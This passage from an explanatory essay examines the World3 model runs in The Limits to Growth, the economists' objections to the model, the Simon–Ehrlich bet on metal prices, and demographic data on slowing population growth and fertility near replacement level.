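- **Pollution** at ten times the 1970 level shortens life by 1%, and at a hundred times by 80%.
- **Crowding** has a smaller effect.

In the model, a population with three times the subsistence amount of food and very good health services has a life expectancy of about 70 years. If food drops to subsistence and the health services disappear, life expectancy falls to 28.

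Meadows and colleagues had almost no data on how global pollution affects lifespan and called their curve a "best guess". They tried several other curves, and the general course of the run stayed much the same. They argued that the same was true of the whole model, in which different numbers might change the date of a collapse but the feedback loops determined whether one would happen.

### The runs that end in collapse

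The first run, which the team called the standard run, assumes no great change in human values or in how the world system works. In the other runs, the team removed one obstacle to growth after another, with most of the changes taking effect in the simulated year 1975.

| Run | What the team assumed | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | No great change | Resource exhaustion |
| Doubled resources | Twice as many resources | Pollution |
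| Recycling | Also, industry needs a quarter as much new material per unit of output | Pollution |
| Pollution control | Also, a quarter as much pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| Doubled yields | Pollution-control run, plus twice the food per hectare | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control | Pollution-control run, plus no unwanted births | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All combined | Everything above | Food, resources and pollution together |

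The standard run matches the broad course of history from 1900 to 1970, when about 95% of the resources are still in the ground. It later collapses because the model assumes that extraction takes more capital as resources run down. While more than 60% of resources remain, mining and drilling take up 5% of industrial capital. The share is 10% when half the resources remain, 20% at 40%, and 50% at 30%. Between the half-way point and 30%, the same factories therefore produce about 44% less for every other purpose. Soon industry cannot replace the machines that wear out. Farming and medicine fail along with it, because by then they depend on fertiliser, energy and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, and then lack of food and health care drives up the death rate.

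Doubling the resources delays their exhaustion only a little, because industry uses them faster every year. If use grows by 4% a year, a supply that would have lasted 250 years at a constant rate lasts only 60, and twice that supply lasts 76. In the model run with doubled resources, industry grows larger than before and pollution rises with it. At a hundred times the 1970 level, pollutants take about five times as long to break down, so they accumulate even faster. Pollution at thirty times the 1970 level hardly affects human lifespan directly, but it destroys soil fertility at a rate of 50% a year. The death rate then climbs steeply, both from lack of food and from pollution itself.

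Recycling and cheap nuclear power, which makes poorer ores usable, remove the resource shortage. Industrial output, food and services rise a little higher than in the previous run before pollution brings them down. Population reaches about the same peak but falls more suddenly, and to a lower level.

In this run of the model, pollution control works, and neither pollution nor a shortage of resources becomes a problem. Farmers raise yields to as much as seven times the 1900 average, but towns and erosion take some of the farmland, and eventually no new land is left. As food per person falls, the world shifts money from industry to farming. Industry then has less to invest and begins to shrink. When food per person falls to subsistence level, deaths increase.

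**Doubled yields** postpone this, and for a short time the average person in the world is nearly as well off as an American in 1970. But industrial output soon quadruples, which cancels out the pollution controls. Growth of 7% a year cancels out a fourfold improvement in only 20 years.

If the model assumes perfect birth control instead of higher yields, population grows more slowly but doesn't stop growing, because couples in the model still want fairly large families.

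**Combining all of these** still ends growth before 2100, because three crises occur at once. The model assumes that intensive farming wears out the soil, and land that yields five times its natural crop erodes about 18 times as fast as land farmed at its natural yield. Harvests fall, a large and prosperous population depletes its resources, and pollution rises sharply again.

The team concluded that technology alone could not prevent collapse. The runs show only that one-time improvements could not, because steady exponential growth in population and industry eventually overtakes a single improvement of any size. If recycling, cleaner production and crop yields had also improved by some percentage every year, they would have come much closer to keeping up. Economists soon made this one of their main objections. *The Limits to Growth* argued, however, that each further gain costs more than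 the last. For example, food output rose by 34% between 1951 and 1966, while annual investment in nitrate fertiliser rose by 146% and annual pesticide use by 300%.

### The runs that avoid collapse

To get a stable world, the team had to weaken the growth loops directly. They first stopped the model's population growth in 1975 by setting births equal to deaths, but industry kept growing, used up the resources and collapsed. When they also halted the growth of industrial capital in 1985, the world reached a comfortable plateau but eventually ran short of resources anyway.

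The version that lasted, the stabilised world, combined both limits with a long list of other changes:

- Industry uses a quarter as much material, and produces a quarter as much pollution, per unit of output.
- People spend more on education and health and less on manufactured goods.
- Society invests in enough food for everybody, even where it does not pay.
- Farmers use some of their capital to protect and enrich the soil.
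- Machinery and buildings last longer.

Population stays only a little above its 1970 level. People live nearly 70 years on average and have more than twice as much food as in 1970. Average income is about $1,800 a year, roughly what Europeans earned then and half of what Americans did.

Meadows and colleagues admitted that setting births equal to deaths overnight is easy mathematically but very hard socially, so they tried a milder version, with perfect birth control and a desired family size of two children. Population momentum then carried the total well above that of the stabilised world, and everyone was somewhat poorer, but there was still no collapse. When they postponed the same policies until 2000, food and resource shortages appeared before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the modelled world used about as many resources as it would have needed from 1975 to 2100 without the delay.

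### Why delays cause overshoot

World3 contains many other delays. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, new farmland and factories take years to develop, and some cancers appear up to 20 years after exposure to a carcinogen. The team also simulated DDT in the environment, assuming that farmers phased it out gradually between 1970 and 2000. In the simulation, the amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after use began to fall, and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

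Delays do the most harm when growth is fast, because growth continues at full speed until people feel the limit. Suppose a population grows at a rate r, and the effects of passing a limit arrive L years late. By then the population exceeds the limit by a factor of

e^(rL)

With a delay of 20 years, this gives:

| What is growing | Rate per year | Size when the limit is felt |
|---|---|---|
| World population around 1970 | 2.1% | About 1.5 times the limit |
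| World population today | 0.85% | About 1.2 times the limit |
| Industrial output in the 1960s | 7% | About 4 times the limit |

If the Earth could safely support 8 billion people, the population would reach about 12 billion before anyone noticed a problem at the 1970 growth rate, and about 9.5 billion at today's rate. The industrial figure explains why most of the trouble in World3 comes from industry rather than population.

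This simple formula assumes that growth does not slow before the effects arrive. In Hutchinson's delayed logistic equation, growth slows as the limit approaches. A 20-year delay then causes only a slight overshoot at the 1970 growth rate and none at today's. But population momentum, which can last up to 70 years, makes the effective delay longer.

If the limit stays the same, a population at 1.2 times that limit has to shrink by about a sixth, and much of that decline could come from fewer births. The collapses in World3 are much steeper because soil, resources and the environment's ability to absorb waste all deteriorate during the overshoot.

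The Limits to Growth used whaling as its real-world example. Whalers had depleted one species after another and responded to each shortage with more powerful ships. Meadows and colleagues expected both the whales and the industry to die out unless whalers accepted a limit on their catch. Governments did impose a limit, though very late. A moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, before the final collapse, and several species have since recovered.

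### What the book did and did not predict

Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They left the vertical scales off their graphs and said that the exact timing of events had no meaning. They compared the model to someone who knows that a ball thrown upward will slow down, stop and fall, but not how high it will go or where it will land. They said the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins, because people would surely change their behaviour after that. Even by the team's own account, then, the graphs are not a reliable guide to the size and speed of the die-offs or to the rise in births that accompanies them.

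One chapter earlier, however, *The Limits to Growth* says that if nothing important changed, growth in both population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The book's first conclusion is that a sudden, uncontrollable decline is the most probable result if existing trends continue. These are conditional predictions, and many readers understandably remembered them better than the caveats.

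The predictions in *The Limits to Growth* are hard to test because they assume no major change in the system. If couples all over the world decide to have one or two children, it is unclear whether that counts as a major change or as the ordinary effect of rising incomes, which the model already includes. The prediction that population growth will stop within a century would also come true if low birth rates ended it, but that is not the future the book warned about.

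People have also blamed *The Limits to Growth* for forecasts it did not make. One table lists how long known reserves of 19 resources would last. Gold would last 11 years at constant use, 9 years if use kept growing, and 29 years if use kept growing and there were five times as much gold. Oil would last 31, 20 and 50 years under the same assumptions. Critics later quoted the shortest figures as predictions that gold would run out by 1981 and oil by the early 1990s. The book explains that actual availability depends on ore quality, mining technology, prices and substitutes, and its standard run uses a much larger 250-year supply. It claimed that most of the important non-renewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, around 2070, if use kept growing as expected.

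Some of the book's shorter-range statements can now be checked. It correctly said that population growth could not stop before 2000. It projected about 7 billion people in that year, barring a sharp rise in deaths, but the actual figure was a little under 6.2 billion, and the world reached 7 billion in about 2011. It also warned of a "desperate land shortage" before 2000 if population growth and the amount of land needed to feed each person stayed the same. Neither stayed the same, because population growth slowed and yields rose.

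The Club of Rome's executive committee wrote in a commentary added to the book that it would be "only too happy" if its assessment proved too gloomy. It also predicted that readers would resist the conclusions. It expected some to trust in technology, some to wait for something to turn up, and many to believe that birth rates would fall before any catastrophe.

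## The economists' objections and the bet on resource prices

The Club of Rome had expected readers to resist the conclusions of *The Limits to Growth*, and economists resisted them most strongly. They argued that the computer runs ended in collapse because of a handful of assumptions about birth rates, technology and prices, and that better assumptions produced a different outcome. Few of them denied that population, pollution and resources were serious problems. The modellers replied to most of these objections, and some of their replies were good.

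### Nordhaus and Forrester on population

William Nordhaus, a young Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, published the best-known attack in December 1973 under the title "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He aimed it at Forrester's *World Dynamics* because the equations of World3 were not yet public. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had taken none of the model's relationships from data or earlier research. He then built a simplified version and changed three assumptions:

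- Population growth falls as people get richer. In *World Dynamics* it rises, which keeps pulling everyone back towards starvation.
- Technology keeps improving, so the same labour, machinery and materials yield more each year. Forrester had assumed no such progress.
- Producers can replace a scarce resource with labour, capital or something more plentiful.

These changes reversed the model's result, and living standards kept rising. Nordhaus told the journalist Willem Oltmans, in *On Growth* (1974), that changing the population assumption alone made the outcome entirely different. With a constant or slowly shrinking population, the modelled world became richer than any society had ever been.

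Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misread the model. He had plotted one relationship, with food, crowding and pollution held constant, against data from real countries, where all three varied. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as they do in the data. Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), by the chemist Ugo Bardi, sides with Forrester on this point.

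The tables in *World Dynamics* let a reader check the dispute. If only the material standard of living changes, they give these rates:

| Living standard (1970 = 1) | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 50 | −0.6% |
| 1 | 40 | 28 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 34 | 20 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 28 | 14 | 1.4% |

Forrester was right that births fall with income in his model, but deaths fall too, and wealth alone never brings population growth below about 1.4% a year. In nearly all rich countries today, women have too few children to replace themselves. Nordhaus was therefore right about the assumption that matters most in the long run. His objection applies less strongly to World3, where births fall further, though even there the richest couples want more than two children as long as incomes grow.

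In 1972, according to Hecox, the World Bank economist Mahbub ul Haq pointed out that fertility was already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate figures. He expected the world's population growth rate to level off during the 1970s and decline after about 1980, but it had peaked by 1972.

The complaint about missing data is harder to settle. Bardi answers that Forrester and the MIT team chose their constants so that the models would match world history since 1900. Nordhaus partly conceded this in 1992, for World3's population equations. But that history is 70 years of fairly smooth growth, which a great many models could reproduce. It contains almost no information about what happens when a world economy runs short of resources, which is where World3's predictions differ from those of its critics.

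### One-time improvements and steady progress

When *The Limits to Growth* came out, Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, economists at the Washington institute Resources for the Future, made a simpler objection. They said the model decided the outcome in advance by having population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while the remedies came in single steps.

A group at the University of Sussex tested this after the MIT team gave them its unpublished technical documentation. When the group let resource discovery and pollution control improve by a small percentage each year, the collapses were postponed indefinitely. H. S. D. Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt edited the results as *Models of Doom* (1973).

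This depends on how fast industry grows. Suppose pollution per unit of output falls by 2% a year. After 70 years it is a quarter of what it was, the same reduction the MIT team assumed would happen all at once in 1975. If industrial output grows by 7% a year, total pollution still rises about 28-fold. If output grows by 3%, which is closer to what has happened since 1970, pollution only doubles. Steady progress doesn't guarantee safety, but combined with slow growth it postpones the limits by a very long time.

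The Sussex group also accused the MIT team of designing the model to collapse. Cassen and Cointe (2022), in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*, describe the team's published "Response to Sussex", which divided technologies into those already in use, those feasible but not yet in use, and those that nobody could yet build. World3 included the first two groups. The team left out the third because it did not want the future to depend on inventions that did not exist, or on side effects that nobody could assess.

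This caution is reasonable as a rule for making policy, but as a forecast it assumes that invention stops, which would have been among the worst assumptions to make about the last two centuries. A forecaster who applied it in 1900 would have left out nitrogen fertiliser made from the air, which now helps to grow food for nearly half the world's people.

Hecox noted that the critics had also not explained why they could ignore the delay between causing a problem and recognising it. The critics expected people to respond to pollution because it would first become unbearable in particular places, and this happened with some pollutants. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972 and took lead out of petrol, and the lead in American children's blood has since fallen by more than 90%. But the delay matters more for pollutants that spread worldwide before anyone feels much harm.

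### How sensitive were the models?

In 1976 P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh published a systematic test of the MIT team's claim that the exact numbers in its World3 model did not affect whether a collapse happened. They reported that changing just three of those numbers by 10% each, in the simulated year 1975, prevented the population collapse of the standard run.

Small changes to World3's assumptions can have large effects because industrial growth in the model is a small difference between two large flows. Each year, investment adds roughly 11% to the stock of machinery and wear removes roughly 7%, leaving growth of about 4%. If machines wear out 10% sooner, each produces 10% less, and people consume a 10% larger share of industrial output, then investment adds about 9%, wear removes about 8%, and growth drops to around 1%.

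This weakens the claim that collapse is a robust result. It also supports the book's main recommendation, since much slower industrial growth prevents the collapse in the model. The resources are still finite, so they are still exhausted, but later.

Other researchers' models predicted different futures depending on their assumptions. In 1972 Robert Boyd added technology as a variable to Forrester's model, which then predicted lasting prosperity instead of collapse. Cassen and Cointe describe an Argentine model, built to study how poor countries could meet their basic needs, in which production outgrew population if technology progressed. Without that progress, the poor stayed poor. By 1977 the demographer Nathan Keyfitz was trying to explain, in *Understanding World Models*, why computer models of the world predicted anything from mass starvation in the twenty-first century to universal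 prosperity. Allen (1975), in the RAND Corporation paper *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated their model's value for making policy.

### How much progress is enough?

Nordhaus returned to the subject when three members of the MIT team published a sequel. In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), he replaced the computer model with a formula that fits on one line. Output depends on technology, labour, capital, land and natural resources, and he gave the last four weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, about equal to their shares of income. Output per person then keeps rising as long as

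h > 0.2n + 0.1μ

Here h is the yearly rate of technological progress, n is population growth, and μ is the share of the remaining resources that people use up each year. The 0.2 is the combined weight of land and resources, which don't increase when population does.

If population grows by 1% a year and resource use is 0.5% of the remaining stock, progress has to exceed 0.25% a year, or about 0.5% at the 1970 population growth rate of 2.1%. The rich countries had historically managed 1% to 2%, well above either threshold, so on these numbers growth can continue. A model that sets h, the rate of progress, to zero must end in decline.

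But the formula assumes that the weights never change, however scarce resources become, which means that capital and labour can always make up for missing materials. Nordhaus called an input "essential" if capital and labour cannot replace it. As an essential resource runs short, its weight rises towards 1, and in the extreme case progress has to exceed n + μ. In his example that is 1.5% a year, which is within the historical range rather than comfortably below it.

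Nordhaus accepted that this made the dispute empirical, and that critics who called collapse impossible had gone too far. He also wrote that "a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". The evidence he collected was mixed. Output per hour in American copper mining rose by 6% a year between 1973 and 1989, far faster than in the rest of the economy, but in oil and gas it fell by 3.5% a year. World3 assumes that extraction takes more capital as ores get poorer. The copper figure does not test this directly, because bigger machines can raise both output per worker and capital costs.

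### The missing prices

Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, where World3 was built, and Carl Kaysen, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, thought the model's worst omission was the price system. When a metal becomes scarce, its price goes up. Manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, scrap dealers collect more, and mining companies look for new deposits and open poorer ones. All of this starts long before the metal runs out. In World3, people's use of resources depends on how rich they are and does not respond to scarcity until industry begins to fail.

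*The Limits to Growth* did take some account of prices. One chapter simulates the supply of a single metal, chromium, as extraction costs rise, mining methods improve and buyers turn to substitutes. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at constant use, or 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year. With the economic responses included, they lasted about 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20 more.

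A chromium shortage of this kind is not a collapse, though, because people gradually stop using the metal as it becomes expensive. World3 combines all its resources into one, which optimistically lets any metal replace any other. But it leaves out replacements from outside that single resource, such as glass fibre for copper telephone cable or sunlight for coal.

The modellers had a stronger case on pollution. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so no price rises as pollution builds up in it. Nordhaus said in 1974 that prices had failed for this reason and that governments would have to act. Economists at the time were much more confident about resources that somebody could own and sell. Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate*, for example, denied that there were global physical limits to economic growth within any period relevant to policy.

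### Reserves, resources and copper

Much of the confusion about running out of minerals comes from the word "reserves". A mineral reserve is the amount that companies have located and could extract at a profit with today's prices and methods. The total resource also includes deposits that are too poor to mine profitably and deposits that nobody has found yet. Reserves can grow even while miners dig them up, because exploration, better technology or a higher price adds to them. They can also shrink suddenly if the price falls.

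Companies have little reason to prove reserves far in advance, because drilling costs money now and, at an interest rate of 8%, a dollar of profit 40 years away is worth less than five cents today. For many metals, known reserves therefore stay around a few decades of use, and the number of years found by dividing reserves by yearly use depends more on how far ahead mining companies plan than on how much metal is in the Earth.

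*The Limits to Growth*, for example, lists copper reserves of 308 million tons, or about 280 million tonnes. These would last 36 years at constant use, 21 years if use grew by 4.6% a year, and 48 years if use grew at that rate but reserves were five times as large. The book said these figures were not forecasts, but taken as forecasts, they would have copper running out in 2006, 1991 and 2018 respectively.

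Between 1970 and 2024 the world mined roughly 700 million tonnes of copper, two and a half times the reserves in the table. In 2024 the US Geological Survey put the remaining reserves at about 980 million tonnes, around 40 years of use. Some of the increase came from discoveries like Escondida in Chile, found in 1981 and now the world's largest copper mine, and some from chemical methods that recover copper from ore miners used to leave in heaps. The copper mined since 1970 and the remaining reserves add up to six times the 1970 figure, so even the "five times" column was too low.

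New supply is only part of the explanation, because demand also grew more slowly than the book assumed. At the assumed rate of 4.6% a year, copper use would have grown 11-fold between 1970 and 2024, but it grew between three- and fourfold.

Copper is still finite. The Geological Survey estimated in 2015 that identified and undiscovered resources together came to 5.6 billion tonnes. At the present rate of mining, that would last about 240 years, close to the 250 years that World3 assumed for resources in general. If mining keeps growing at its average pace since 1970, about 2.4% a year, it would last only about 80 years, so the book's point about exponential growth still applies. However, copper can be recycled, and a good deal of today's supply already comes from scrap.

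### Simon's bet with Ehrlich

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Illinois, took the case against scarcity further than Nordhaus or Solow. He had supported population control in the 1960s but changed his mind when he found little evidence that population growth made countries poorer. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) he argued that a growing population causes shortages, which raise prices and so encourage people to find new sources or substitutes. Simon thought this usually left everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. He expected raw materials to keep getting cheaper relative to wages and other goods, as most of them had for a century or more.

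Ehrlich wrote in 1974 that the world would enter an age of genuine scarcity before 1985, with many key minerals nearing depletion. In 1980 Simon offered to bet against anyone who believed this. His opponent could choose any raw material whose price governments did not control, and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted, together with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren.

Ehrlich and his friends chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September 1980 they bought, on paper, $200 worth of each. If the $1,000 bundle cost more ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. They could lose at most the value of the bundle, while Simon's possible loss had no upper limit.

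World population grew by more than 800 million over those ten years, a larger increase than in any previous decade. Yet the prices of all five metals fell after adjusting for inflation, and those of tin and tungsten fell by more than half. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07. He did not think he had lost the argument, and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports that all is well as he passes the tenth floor.

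### Other decades and what a price can show

Simon was lucky with the timing of the bet. Metal prices had soared in the 1970s, so the bet began when they were high, and a deep recession followed almost immediately. The price of tin crashed in 1985 because an international cartel that had been supporting it ran out of money. Neither the recession nor the tin crash had much to do with how much metal was in the ground or how good people were at finding substitutes.

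In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet for every starting year between 1900 and 1998, using the same five metals and adjusting for inflation.

| Length of bet | Number of periods | Ehrlich wins | Ehrlich's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99 | 61.6% | 12.8% |
| 25 years | 84 | 59.5% | 15.0% |

The decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side of the bet. The best was 1998 to 2008, when China was building very rapidly. Kiel and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the bet as an argument against environmental regulation.

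Kiel and colleagues are right that one decade proves little, but their own figures don't prove much for Ehrlich either. The 99 periods overlap heavily, because the decade from 1950 and the decade from 1951 share nine years. The data contain only about ten separate decades, and a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten throws 38% of the time. The average gains are also small. A rise of 12.8% over ten years is 1.2% a year, and a rise of 15% over 25 years is under 0.6% a year. If the world were running out of metal, prices ought to rise faster than that. They also cite earlier researchers who found that Simon would have won a single bet covering the whole twentieth century.

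The bet fairly tested Ehrlich's belief that key minerals would soon become scarce, and he was wrong. It did not test *The Limits to Growth*, because the World3 model gave no reason to expect metal prices to rise in the 1980s. In World3, extraction becomes costlier only after people have used up 40% of all resources, and the standard run had not come near that point by 1990. Metal prices also don't reflect the loss of things that nobody buys and sells, such as a stable climate or groundwater that farmers pump for free.

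In the mid-1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air, and the amount of tropical forest. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on measures of how people lived, such as life expectancy, and compared the offer to betting on the condition of a track instead of how fast the athletes would run. They never agreed on terms, and Simon died in 1998.

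## How population growth slowed after 1968

A die-off would show up first in death rates, not in the metal prices that Simon and Ehrlich bet on. The UN Population Division estimates births and deaths for every country back to 1950. It published its latest full set of estimates in July 2024, so its figures from 2024 onwards are short-range projections.

The table below starts in 1968, the year *The Population Bomb* was published. It uses UN estimates, including yearly births and deaths from Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) and 2026 figures from *All countries* by INED, the French national institute for demographic studies.

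| | 1968 | 1990 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population (billions) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Growth per year | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Births per 1,000 people | 34.4 | 26.9 | 20.4 | 16.0 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Total fertility rate | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Life expectancy (years) | 56 | 64 | 70 | 74 |

Growth slowed entirely because the birth rate fell. It dropped by about 18 per thousand people, while the death rate dropped by about 6, which by itself would have sped up growth. If the birth rate had stayed at its 1968 level while deaths fell as they did, the world's population would now be growing by about 2.7% a year, close to the 2.8% that Malthus gave for unchecked growth.

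World population is still rising. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 132 million births and 63 million deaths for 2025, so the world gained about 69 million people that year, or roughly 190,000 a day.

The slowdown took a long time to show in the totals. According to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), the growth rate peaked in 1963, five years before Ehrlich's book came out. But a smaller percentage of a larger population can still mean more people, and the yearly increase kept rising until about 1990, when it reached 94 million. Births peaked in 2012, at 146 million. They had dipped in the 1990s, then recovered because the many girls born in the 1980s had reached childbearing age.

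### The two jumps in world deaths

Since 1950, annual deaths worldwide have jumped sharply only twice. The famine in China raised them from 46.5 million in 1958 to 54.6 million in 1960. The Covid-19 pandemic raised them from 58.4 million in 2019 to 63.5 million in 2020 and 69.7 million in 2021. Life expectancy fell by about 3.8 years in the famine and 1.7 years in the pandemic, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*. Deaths also had small bumps in 1971 and 1994, probably from the Bangladesh war and the Rwandan genocide.

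The COVID-19 pandemic caused roughly 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about one person in 500, on top of the rise of about half a million deaths a year already under way as the population aged. It raised the world's death rate to 8.8 per thousand in 2021, the same as in 1996. The population still grew by 64 million that year, and stopping growth would have taken about seven times as many extra deaths as the pandemic caused in 2021. Deaths fell back to 62.3 million in 2022, and life expectancy reached 73.3 years in 2024, above its level before the pandemic.

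The crude death rate will be a poor warning sign of a die-off from now on, since it can rise just because a population is aging. In 2026 Europe has 11.4 deaths per thousand people and Africa has 7.5, although Europeans live about 15 years longer, because 21% of Europeans are 65 or over and only 4% of Africans are. The UN expects the world to age in the same way. It projects that yearly deaths will almost double by 2100, to 123 million, and that the death rate will return to about 12 per thousand, its level in the early 1970s, even as people live longer than they do now.

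### Where population is already falling

Population had already peaked in 63 countries and areas by 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. These places hold 28% of the world's people, about three fifths of them in China. The UN expects their combined population to shrink by 14% over the next thirty years. The Economics Observatory notes that about two thirds of humanity live in countries where women have too few children to replace their own generation. Many of those countries are still growing because of population momentum or immigration.

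In the largest shrinking countries, deaths now far outnumber births, even though people there live longer than the world average or close to it.

| Country | Year | Births | Deaths | Deaths per birth | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2025 | 7.9 million | 11.3 million | 1.4 | about 79 |
| Japan | 2024 | 0.69 million | 1.61 million | 2.3 | 84 |
| South Korea | 2024 | 0.24 million | 0.36 million | 1.5 | nearly 84 |
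| Russia | 2024 | 1.22 million | 1.82 million | 1.5 | 73 |

China's population has been shrinking for four years, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* In 2016 it had 17.9 million births and 9.8 million deaths. By 2025 births had fallen by 10 million and deaths had risen by 1.5 million, so the drop in births accounts for nearly seven eighths of the shift from growth to decline. Life expectancy rose by more than two years over the same period, so the extra deaths came from ageing. Emigration was too small to matter much.

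Japan is much further along. Since 1973, yearly births have fallen by about 1.4 million, and yearly deaths have risen by about 0.9 million as the large generations born in the early twentieth century and the postwar years grew old. In the year to October 2024, deaths exceeded births by about 890,000. Net immigration of about 340,000 made up part of the difference, so the population fell by 550,000.

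South Korea had more deaths than births for the first time in 2020. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the country's fertility rate has risen two years in a row, but only to about 0.8 children per woman. Immigration has kept the population roughly level.

In eastern Europe, emigration and early deaths have played a much larger part. Bulgaria has lost more than a quarter of its people since the late 1980s, and emigration accounts for perhaps two fifths of that loss. In Lithuania, emigration accounts for well over half of the decline. These shares understate the effect of emigration, because emigrants tend to be young adults, whose children are then born elsewhere.

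Russia in the 1990s comes closest to Malthus's positive check. Russian men lost 6.6 years of life expectancy in the five years to 1994, when it stood at only 57.6. Aris attributes the drop to alcohol, heart disease and violent deaths among men of working age. Between 1987 and 1994, yearly deaths rose by nearly 800,000, but yearly births fell by about 1.1 million, so even here the fall in births did more to turn growth into decline. Immigrants, many of them ethnic Russians from other former Soviet republics, made up for much of the loss.

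Ukraine's losses are more sudden. Our World in Data reports that about 5.7 million more people left than arrived in 2022, roughly one in eight inhabitants. In 2024 officials registered almost three deaths for every birth. Aris quotes a life expectancy of 57.3 years for Ukrainian men, but the figure comes from the co-founder of a volunteer hospital, and it is unclear how he arrived at it. The war has certainly raised the death rate among young men, but emigration has reduced the population by much more.

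According to INED's figures for 2026, deaths exceed births by 3.1 per thousand people in Europe as a whole, but the population is falling by only 1.4 per thousand because immigration makes up for a little over half of the gap.

### Is world fertility already below replacement?

The UN puts world fertility in 2026 at 2.23 children per woman. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement, which has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics.

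*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026) differs from the UN on two numbers. It puts replacement fertility at about 2.2 for the world, allowing for child deaths and for countries with unusually few girls among their newborns. It also estimates fewer births, adjusting the UN's data for newer birth statistics, and arrives at a world fertility rate of at most 2.19. Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, for example, had all recorded fewer births than the UN had assumed.

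Aris reports that 37 countries with recent data had about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. That is only about 1.2% of births worldwide, but correcting for it would lower the UN's global fertility rate from 2.23 to about 2.20, which is roughly replacement level. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick need only a small further correction to put the rate below replacement.

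Much of the disagreement over timing comes from the choice of threshold. Aris says the UN's central projection shows world fertility crossing the threshold in two decades. But UN estimates of world fertility are falling by about 0.01 a year, and at that pace they would reach 2.2 in about 2029.

Fernández-Villaverde has put the crossing earlier. He said in The Spectator in August 2024 that world fertility was already below replacement, and in an interview with Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, he named 2023 as the first year below it, give or take a year. He and Norrick are more careful in their paper, where they give later dates and say it makes little difference whether the crossing came in 2025 or 2026 or will come in 2027.

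His caution is justified, because estimates of world fertility differ by more than that gap. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) gives figures of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. The countries that publish birth figures quickly are also not a fair sample of the world, because they are mostly middle-income or rich, while many of the countries with the highest fertility have little or no recent data. The UN found that fertility had fallen faster than it expected in Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda, and more slowly in Pakistan, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

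World fertility is therefore within a few hundredths of replacement, and the newer birth data make it a little more likely than not that it is already below. Either way, population will keep growing for decades. The UN expects momentum to add about 1.4 billion people by 2054, which is 79% of the growth it projects.

### How good are the counts?

The UN bases its estimates on 1,910 censuses, 3,189 surveys and the birth and death registers of 169 countries. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* cites a finding that civil registration covers only 77% of births. The UN's *Series A 2026*, a regular table of births and deaths by country, marks a register as incomplete if it misses more than a tenth of them. Nigeria last held a census in 2006, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1984. For such countries, demographers mostly work from surveys that ask women about the children they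 have had.

Population estimates can be too high as well as too low. Paraguay's 2022 census counted about 6.1 million people, though officials had expected about 7.5 million. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that the UN also overestimates births in some African countries.

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), of Aalto University in Finland, raised the opposite worry in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*. Gridded datasets are maps that divide census totals among small squares of land. The researchers checked five of them against records from 307 dam projects in 35 countries, where officials had counted the residents to move and compensate them. For the flooded areas, the maps showed 53% to 84% fewer people than the dam records.

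If censuses had missed rural people on that scale, the world would have billions more inhabitants than estimated, which is very unlikely. A map can put too few people in a valley and too many in the nearest town even when the national total is right. The dam records also come from river valleys, which are often more crowded than the land around them, and people have a reason to be counted when compensation is on offer. But censuses do miss people in remote places, and a world total a few percent too low would not be surprising.

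None of this changes the result of the test much. A roughly constant undercount would not change growth rates, and if the true population is larger, the Earth has been feeding even more people than recorded. Governments can hide deaths, as China's did around 1960, but they cannot easily hide the population loss in every later census. A die-off of the size Ehrlich expected in the 1970s would have left a gap of hundreds of millions of people, and the censuses since then contain no such gap.

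### How fast a fertility-led decline is

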